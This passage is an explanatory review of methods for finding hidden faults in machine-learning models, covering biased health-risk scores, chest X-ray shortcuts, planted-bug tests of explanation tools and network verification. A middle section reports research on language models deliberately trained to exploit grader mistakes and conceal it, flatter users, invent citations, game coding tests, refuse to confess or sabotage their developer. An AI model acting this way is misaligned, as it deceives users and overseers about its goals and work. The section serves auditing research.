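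The problem is harder to detect outside medicine. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) discusses hiring and university admissions, where developers often train models on past human decisions as a stand-in for applicants' quality. An auditor of a hiring model has no equivalent of a blood test to show that two applicants with equal scores differ in ability.

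### Whether the new version reached patients

The 2019 paper describes the new target as a first step, with the hope of including improvements in a future version of the product. New York regulators also told the company to stop using the model or show that it had no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). The company thanked the researchers for confirming that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The model did predict cost well, but the regulators objected to using predicted cost to decide who needed care.

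In February 2024, more than four years later, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that he had worked unpaid with the company's technical teams to rebuild the model, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the rebuilt version or the original. In his written testimony he said more firmly that many of the biased models "remain in use today". At the hearing he explained that none of the companies had publicly disavowed such models and that he had seen no evidence that the models had been withdrawn. This is weaker evidence than finding the old score in use at a hospital, but he also had no evidence that the correction had reached patients.

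Some later accounts make the repair sound more complete than the experiments showed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) credits Obermeyer and colleagues with a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. Those experiments are evidence that the new model was fairer, but not that hospitals adopted it or that patients' health improved.

A hospital that buys such a score can find out which version it has more easily than an outside researcher can. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors, and provides a pre-purchase audit checklist and sample contract clauses. Runquist also considers how well this advice works as the US government narrows its own requirements.

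## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

The care-programme score had named features and a known target, so the researchers knew where to look. A chest X-ray model receives only pixels, with no list of what it can detect in them. Besides the lungs, an X-ray shows how the technician positioned the patient, how the scanner processed the image and often a small marker for left or right. These details differ between hospitals, and so does the share of patients who are ill.

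*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) examined how recognising the hospital affects a pneumonia detector. The researchers gathered 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. The table gives each version's AUC on images it had not seen in training.

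| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Models trained only on X-rays from the NIH or only on X-rays from Mount Sinai did worse on X-rays from the other hospital. Their scores also fell on X-rays from Indiana, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so chance could explain that drop.

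The highest score in the table, 0.931, is also the most misleading. Within either hospital, the model was no better than one trained there alone. Its higher score came from comparisons between patients from different hospitals, where it could rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, scored 0.861.

### How a scanner mark comes to predict pneumonia

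Suppose that 30% of the X-rays at hospital A show pneumonia and 1% of those at hospital B. Technicians at A put a metal marker in the corner of each image, and technicians at B do not. The marker has nothing to do with the lungs, but in the pooled data it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by

(0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.01/0.99) ≈ 42

Suppose a faint shadow on the lung doubles the odds of pneumonia. A patient with this shadow has a 46% chance of pneumonia at hospital A and a 2% chance at hospital B. A model that uses the marker gets both numbers right, so it does better in training and on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals. Hospital C then buys the model. C's X-rays have the same marker as A's, but only 1% of them show pneumonia. The model gives C's patients with faint shadows a 46% risk when the true figure is 2%. At a hospital with many pneumonia patients and no marker, it would underestimate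 the risk, which is more dangerous.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by varying the pneumonia rate at each hospital. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The difference in disease rates therefore inflated the internal score. The evidence that it also harmed performance in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had so few cases that the margins of error around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

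A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. A heat map of the network's evidence highlighted the metal markers, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

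A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. They noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

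### COVID-19 detectors trained on two separate sources

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Few images of infected patients were available, so teams often took all the positive cases from one collection and the negative cases from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this near worst-case confounding, because any consistent difference between the collections predicts the disease perfectly.

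*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports results for a detector trained on a rebuilt data set of 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The detector had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images but 0.76 on images from Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A detector trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on images from the first data set, even though its positive and negative training cases came from the same region.

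The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, and it persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. This second result made it unlikely that the drop occurred because the two collections defined the disease differently.

The team then investigated which parts of the X-rays the detectors were using. Saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image corners and the diaphragm. The team also trained generative networks to make positive X-rays look negative, and the reverse. These networks altered the lungs, but often the markers and image borders as well. The detectors' predictions reliably flipped on the altered images, so the alterations covered most of what the detectors relied on.

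Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they gave a negative image the marker from a positive one, the detector's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a change in probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Few if any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the prediction, and both effects held up in a random sample of X-rays.

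These detectors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

### What outside testing and inspection each found

Testing on another hospital's images revealed the fault and measured its size, but a score of 0.76 does not identify a cause. The saliency maps and generated images suggested possible causes, and the marker swaps confirmed one of them. A swap is a black-box test, so anyone who already suspected the markers could have run it without a saliency map. They could also have suspected the markers without using a model, because the differences were plainly visible when DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images in each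 collection.

Researchers could have suspected a problem without data from a second hospital by inspecting saliency maps, because a detector that responds to the corners of an X-ray is suspect wherever it is tested. Inspection could not have shown how far performance would fall, and it works only if someone inspects enough images. Several teams had already checked their COVID-19 detectors with saliency maps, but they published maps for only one to three X-rays each and reported no shortcut. Controlled trials in which researchers plant a shortcut can test how reliably people find one they don't know about this way.

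Outside testing misses shortcuts that also work at the second hospital. In both of DeGrave's data sets, men were more likely to be positive, and a network could predict a patient's sex from X-rays from either source, so some of the 0.76 may come from shortcuts too. Geirhos et al. (2020) describe shortcuts as failing under more challenging conditions, which suggests that a hard enough test will expose them, but testing at a second hospital may not be hard enough.

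Chest drains are a more dangerous example. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that scored 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without them. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so such a model could do well at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Measuring errors separately on images without drains exposes the problem, but someone first has to think of drains and label the images that show them.

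### Which fixes held at new hospitals

The simplest repair is to remove the suspicious part of the image. DeGrave and colleagues cropped each X-ray to its central 75%, which removed the text markers, and retrained the network, but its performance on outside images did not improve. The swaps had shown that the markers mattered, so the most likely explanation is that the retrained network relied on the many other differences between the collections. Masking everything except the lungs may not be enough either. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a detector by Bassi and Attux that first isolated the lungs and still showed signs of bias from its data sources.

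Randomly varying the training images had no reliable effect, and none of the ten network designs that DeGrave and colleagues tried closed the gap. They got a better result by training a detector on positive and negative cases from the same Spanish hospitals and the same period. Its outside AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for the earlier Spanish data set, which had about twenty times as many images. The outside test still took its positive and negative images from different sources, so even this score may partly reflect shortcuts, and saliency maps showed that the detector still paid some attention to them. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

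Adding hospitals without balancing them can make the shortcut more useful, as happened with the pooled pneumonia model. That model had the highest score in Indiana, but the margins of error were wide. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, instead added hospitals during pretraining. Their network first learned general features from unlabelled NIH and Stanford X-rays, and they then trained a pneumonia classifier on NIH labels. The classifier's AUC on a third collection was 0.780, compared with 0.674 when the network was pretrained on ordinary photographs.

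This result is less convincing than it looks. The comparison does not separate the benefit of a second hospital's data from the benefit of pretraining on any X-rays. Also, according to DeGrave's thesis, the third collection was derived from the NIH images, so it hardly counts as data from a new hospital.

Another approach is to penalise the shortcut during training. A second network tries to name the hospital from the first network's features, and training adjusts the first network to lower

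L = L_task − w × L_site

where L_task is the penalty for errors on the main task, L_site is the second network's error and w is the strength of the pressure. The first network does best if its features support the task but do not reveal the hospital. Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, used this kind of pressure to hide whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. Their pneumonia detector improved at an outside hospital.

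Removing information about the hospital from a model's features has worked less well. When Bouaziz and Chebouba tried it, a simple classifier could still identify the hospital from the features 85.0% of the time, compared with 98.9% before and 50% by guessing. The average AUC on the third collection fell from 0.780 to 0.724, and results varied much more between training runs. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found that performance on a new data set first rose and then fell as they increased the pressure on the model to hide the hospital.

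*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) explains that the choice of scanner or hospital often goes together with how ill the patients are, so removing all trace of it can also remove medical information. Removing those traces cannot work at all in the COVID-19 data, because hiding the source would also hide the diagnosis.

*RoentMod* (2025) tests a newer repair, which uses a generative model to add a single disease to real X-rays and then adds the edited images to the training data. This largely corrected the shortcuts on edited images, but it also made the model tend to miss one disease when another was present. On data from other hospitals, models trained on many more real patients did better.

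### Results from current models

Newer medical models still carry information about where an image came from. Foundation models are large networks that developers train once on broad data and reuse for many tasks. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the scanner's manufacturer from their features with 85.7% accuracy, out of 15 manufacturers, and the institution with 46.6%, out of 37 institutions. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that three networks of a widely used design each had a component that focused on corner annotations in 62% to 88% of 200 X-rays. Neither result proves that the diagnoses depend on this information, because a network can contain information that barely affects its output.

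*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) provides more direct evidence that scores depend on circumstances outside the image. The study estimated how likely each patient was to have a disease before the X-ray. The models were worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones when their prior risk was similar. Cancer tests may have the same problem. *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* (ecancer) describes models that predicted a gene mutation from another feature that often accompanies it.

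Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, 2026) trained two networks on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Both networks still ranked patients well. On the diseases shared by the NIH and Stanford datasets, the better network's average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH images to 0.824 on Stanford images. On the diseases shared by the NIH and Hanoi datasets, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The rise may reflect cleaner labels, since five radiologists had agreed on each diagnosis in Hanoi.

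The cut-offs for reporting a disease did not transfer. With the cut-off chosen at the NIH, the better network detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs there but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well by how likely they were to have the condition. A hospital that had checked only the AUC, which measures this ranking, would have missed the failure. Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the cut-offs on a local sample before use.

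Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a saliency map can warn a doctor that an individual answer is wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the better network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by the maps slightly raised the rate. The network usually relied on evidence in the chest for false findings as well as true ones, so their maps looked equally plausible. DeGrave and colleagues had instead used maps to find a pattern across many images that they could then test by editing. For warnings about individual patients, Chapagai and colleagues advise hospitals to rely on the model's confidence, and to use any labelled local cases to adjust the cut-offs and confidence scores.

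## Experiments with planted bugs: who finds them, and with what tools

Saliency maps exposed several shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors, but nobody knew how many others they had missed. To measure how well a debugging tool works, researchers need a model whose faults they already know, so they deliberately train one to have a particular fault. They check that the fault is there, then give the model to investigators who do not know what the fault is. They can then count how often the investigators find it. They can also include sound models to count false alarms, and give the same model to investigators with different tools to compare the tools.

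### Four planted bugs in image classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in networks that classify pictures:

- a shortcut, created by placing every bird in the training pictures against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest;
- wrong labels on 10% of the training pictures;
- lost weights, where the researchers reset part of a trained network to its untrained state, as a coding error might;
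- unfamiliar inputs, of a kind the network had never trained on.

The network learned the shortcut, and it still sorted images into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy when they showed skies or bamboo forests with no animals.

They then tested whether saliency maps would reveal each bug. The simplest kind of map gives pixel i the value

M_i = |∂F(x)/∂x_i|

where x is the picture and F(x) is the network's score for a class. A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the map over many copies of the picture with random noise added, and integrated gradients add up the slopes along a path from a neutral picture to the real one.

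The maps revealed the shortcut. They highlighted the sky and the bamboo, and closely matched maps of the background without the animal (0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical). They were much less useful for the other bugs. A mislabelled picture produced nearly the same map whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one. Guided backpropagation and several related methods also produced almost the same map after the researchers reset the network's upper layers. These maps barely depend on the weights in those layers, so they cannot reveal a fault there.

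In the human part of the study, 54 people acted as testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the model with the shortcut. Most testers noticed that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the models with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Many people can recognise dog breeds well enough to spot wrong predictions, but someone using a model to read X-rays may not be able to spot its mistakes.

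### Shortcuts the testers did not know about

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers already knew to look at the background. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, distinguished confirming a shortcut that someone already suspects from discovering one that nobody suspects, two tasks that such experiments can easily mix up.

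They planted a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the images of all children who had not reached puberty. To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated

S = P(model assigns x with the tag to class c | model does not assign x to class c)

which is the chance that adding the tag moves an image into the class that goes with it. They counted a model as relying on the tag if S was above 0.85, and as normal if S was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

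When an image contained the tag, the faulty models' maps highlighted it, so someone who suspected the tag could confirm the suspicion. But normal models' maps often highlighted the tag too, although those models ignored it. An investigator who did not suspect the tag might look only at images without it, where the maps did not reliably reveal the fault. No method reliably detected the blur.

The researchers tried two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores, from a method called TCAV, measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, so the user has to think of "hospital tag" before the method can test for it. Training-example rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction. In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, the researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and did not warn the other. The table gives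 the median recommendation on the same five-point scale.

| What testers saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the shortcut model's rating from 4 to 3, which is slightly more cautious but not a rejection. Only testers who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. These results help explain how several teams could publish saliency maps for their COVID-19 detectors and report no shortcut.

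*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. It proposes a score for comparing explanation methods of every type, but a high score does not mean that a person would notice the problem from the explanation. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) had already called for a shared collection of deliberately buggy models, but warned that results from tests on these models might not transfer to real use.

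### A language model with a hidden objective

Investigators can question a language model, which gives them more to work with than they have with an image classifier. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Its researchers had trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic graders used in training, even by exploiting the graders' mistakes, and not to admit this when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

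The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. Between them, the successful teams used unusual prompts, searches of the training data and a tool called a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. These numbers are its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

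x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Each d is a pattern, a measures how strongly it is present, b is a constant, and training pushes most of the a's to zero. Researchers or another language model label each pattern by looking at the texts in which its a is high. A pattern that appears mainly in texts about government rules might get the label "regulation". An investigator can then look for labels that seem out of place.

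The result does not show how much reading the activations helped, because the three teams with that access also had the training data. It also comes from a single game with four teams and one model, and a team that has learned the answer cannot play again.

Automated investigators can repeat the game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an agent that found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's own release checks. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The three sabotage models had not been trained to hide what they did, so this was an easier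 case than the hidden objective.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

AuditBench lets researchers compare tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

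The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right, which is a generous standard. The investigator did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
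|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts at once. It accounts for most of the gain, because without it the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat. The investigator often didn't use the techniques at all. It never tried raw-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

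Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models but not others. The five tools of this kind raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group as a whole.

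Tools that use a model's activations did help with particular behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. On one model, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator saw patterns related to AI policy and criticism of government, asked about the subject, and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. Raw-text completion with a helper, which needs no access to activations, exposed it in 15. No tool that used activations helped to find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The investigator found that bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it produced users who said they worked there.

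Evidence from inside a model helps only if the investigator knows how to use it. In the models that cheated on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder showed patterns about programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Altering activations to increase honesty did harm, because the altered models often produced false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the investigator matters as much as the technique behind it, though they say this may become less true as investigators grow more capable. Language models have improved a great deal since Haiku 4.5.

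### When a model gives its own reasons

Black-box tools do well partly because many models reveal their reasons when prompted in the right way. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. A third of the models were trained to give their true reasons, a third were trained to give false ones, and a third weren't trained to give reasons.

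An automated investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict its decisions on new cases. The table shows its accuracy with different kinds of extra information. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Extra information | Models without training in giving reasons | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
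| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true. When they were false, or the model had not learned to give any, the best tool was relevance patching, a relative of the saliency map that scores each fact by its influence on the output. On models without training in giving reasons, an investigator using relevance patching scored 78.4 out of 100 at finding which facts the rule used, compared with 61.6 for an investigator with only the ten decisions. Much of that advantage disappeared in the predictions, because predicting also required working out exact thresholds, such as how high a risk score had to be.

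The sparse autoencoder showed what information the model had represented, but it did no better than chance at separating the facts that mattered to the decision from those that did not. Similarly, medical image models contained traces of scanner manufacturers, but it was unclear whether these affected the models' decisions.

### Planted bugs in medical models

In the audit of stroke models, GPT-6 Astra found nearly every planted flaw by querying the models, missing only the smallest reversed risk factor. Liu and Yang also wrote a simpler tool, an ordinary program that searched each model's predictions for the same three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. They wrote the program knowing which kinds they had planted, and the language model's instructions also named all three. The test is therefore closer to checking for known kinds of flaw than to discovering unexpected ones.

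The language model listed the planted flaw first in 68 of its 69 successful runs. But it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, so even the first problem it lists needs checking. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also let it load the weights. Its descriptions of those networks then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in their outputs, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them.

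In *How to train your model organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases that a medical language model might pick up in training. Some models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. An automated investigator saw ten biased answers, questioned the model, and described the bias it suspected. A judge rated the description from 1 to 5.

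Across 163 models, the benefit of looking inside depended on the bias. All three tools that used activations helped to identify the racial bias, but altering activations to increase honesty lowered the average rating for the age bias by 0.21 points. Questioning alone worked better on models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match). Like Pando, this result suggests that an investigator may not need to look inside a model that states its real reasons.

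### How far planted bugs resemble natural ones

A planted bug may be unusually easy to identify from a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 language models before and after training on a single narrow subject. Even on unrelated text, the change in activations revealed the subject, and an investigator that used this change did much better than one that could only question the model. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong. Companies normally train models on many kinds of data at once, which would leave weaker and more scattered traces.

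Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how easily their tools could detect planted behaviours, using 61 models and seven training methods. The results depended strongly on the training method, the behaviour and the model. A behaviour was often harder to find when they mixed it into the model's ordinary training instead of adding it afterwards.

Unrealistic training can also make such tools look worse than they are. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that does less damage to a model's general abilities. The models that recovered the most ability tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations partway through the network into words. Among their medical models, those with the racial bias revealed more if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, but those with the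 gender bias revealed less if they had remained better at conversation. A success rate on planted bugs can therefore overestimate or underestimate the success rate on natural ones.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary language models instead of planting bugs. They searched the models' answers, mostly to real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find the cause of the behaviour. In one case, the names of a function's inputs led the model Gemma to misstate the range of the random numbers the short function produced. Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 answers when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". This is the same kind of test as swapping the markers on an X-ray. A full investigation cost about one or two dollars.

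Karvonen and colleagues used the known results of these experiments to test tools that read activations. They had another language model read a conversation and predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with a sparse autoencoder, or with either of two tools that describe activations in words, than with the conversation alone. This held for predictors from three companies.

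Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool had worked on planted bugs because a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of a natural error is often an ordinary detail of the prompt, such as a name. The tools' output usually included both the detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, the detail was identified as the cause of the behaviour in the output for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

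The test was limited because the predictor could read activations but not change them, and changing them is a stronger way to find a cause. It also covered only behaviours that a prompt edit could explain, so the result is weaker evidence about faults with no clear trigger in the prompt.

Companies already use such tools on faults of that kind. When Anthropic (2026) audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it used a tool from Karvonen's test that turns activations into written descriptions. In one published case, a model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The tool pointed to faulty training records, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in their original language. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in four published cases including this one, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

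Anthropic can check a good guess by searching its own training data for the mismatched records and retraining without them. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that before a model's release, outside auditors can generally only query it. They could make the same guess but would have to ask the company whether it was right.

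## Repairing weights directly: an aircraft network and a language model's facts

Retraining without the faulty records can remove the cause of a bug, but a large network can take weeks to retrain, and its makers may no longer have the original data. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the failed cases alone, is faster, but the network may lose other abilities. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) propose calculating the smallest change to the weights that corrects the error. Other researchers use similar calculations to change single facts in language models.

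### The smallest correction to two weights

The last layer of a network often does something simple. It multiplies each feature it receives from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are two features and the weights are (1, 1). An input with features (1, 2) scores 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3, but the right score is 1. Many changes to the weights would lower this score by 2. The smallest one, measured by the sum of the squared changes, is

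Δw = (t − w·h) × h / (h·h)

Here h is the list of features, w the weights and t the score wanted. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The score has to change by 1 − 3 = −2 and h·h is 1 + 4 = 5, so the correction is −2 × (1, 2)/5 = (−0.4, −0.8). The new weights are (0.6, 0.2), and the reported input now scores exactly 1. Other inputs change too:

| Features | Score before | Score after | Change |
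|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the reported case | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| (1.1, 1.9) | 3 | 1.04 | −1.96 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The more an input's features overlap with those of the reported case, the more its score changes. If (1.1, 1.9) had the same fault, its lower score shows that the fix generalizes. If 3 was the right score for (2, 1), its fall to 1.4 is a regression, and the fix lacks locality. The formula treats both inputs the same way, so someone has to know the correct scores to tell generalization from regression.

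Engineers can protect (2, 1) by also requiring its score to stay at 3. The only correction that meets both requirements is (0.67, −1.33), which raises the score of (2, −1) from 1 to 3.67. If they also require that score to stay at 1, no correction works, because two weights cannot meet three such requirements. A real layer has many more weights, so it can meet more requirements, but not an unlimited number.

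The result also depends on how we define "smallest". If it means the smallest sum of absolute changes, the correction is (0, −1). This correction also fixes the reported case, but it raises the score of (2, −1) from 1 to 2.

### Safety properties for a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a system that tells a drone how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes, as a possible replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked an early prototype of these networks.

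Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The drone follows the advice with the lowest score.

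A safety property defines a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet throughout it. One property covers another aircraft that is straight ahead and approaching:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the direction to the other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- the two headings are nearly opposite;
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more.

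For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The region contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover them all. Developers had tested the earlier table-based system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give wrong advice between the tested points.

### How a verifier proves a property

Reluplex is a verifier, a program that either proves a property or finds an input that violates it. Most of a network's calculation is linear, meaning that it only multiplies inputs by fixed weights and adds. The exceptions in each ACAS Xu network are 300 units that compute max(0, x), so they pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the verifier knew which units were on (positive) and which were off, a standard method called linear programming could quickly settle whether any input violates the property. But 300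 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, far too many to try one by one. Reluplex avoids most of them:

1. It writes the network as a set of equations and adds the input region and the opposite of the required condition. Any solution is therefore a violation.
2. It starts with trial values, some of which break the rules, and corrects them one at a time.
3. If it has to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
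4. In each case, it uses the known limits on some values to narrow the limits on others. After splitting on about 10% of the units, this often settled all the rest.
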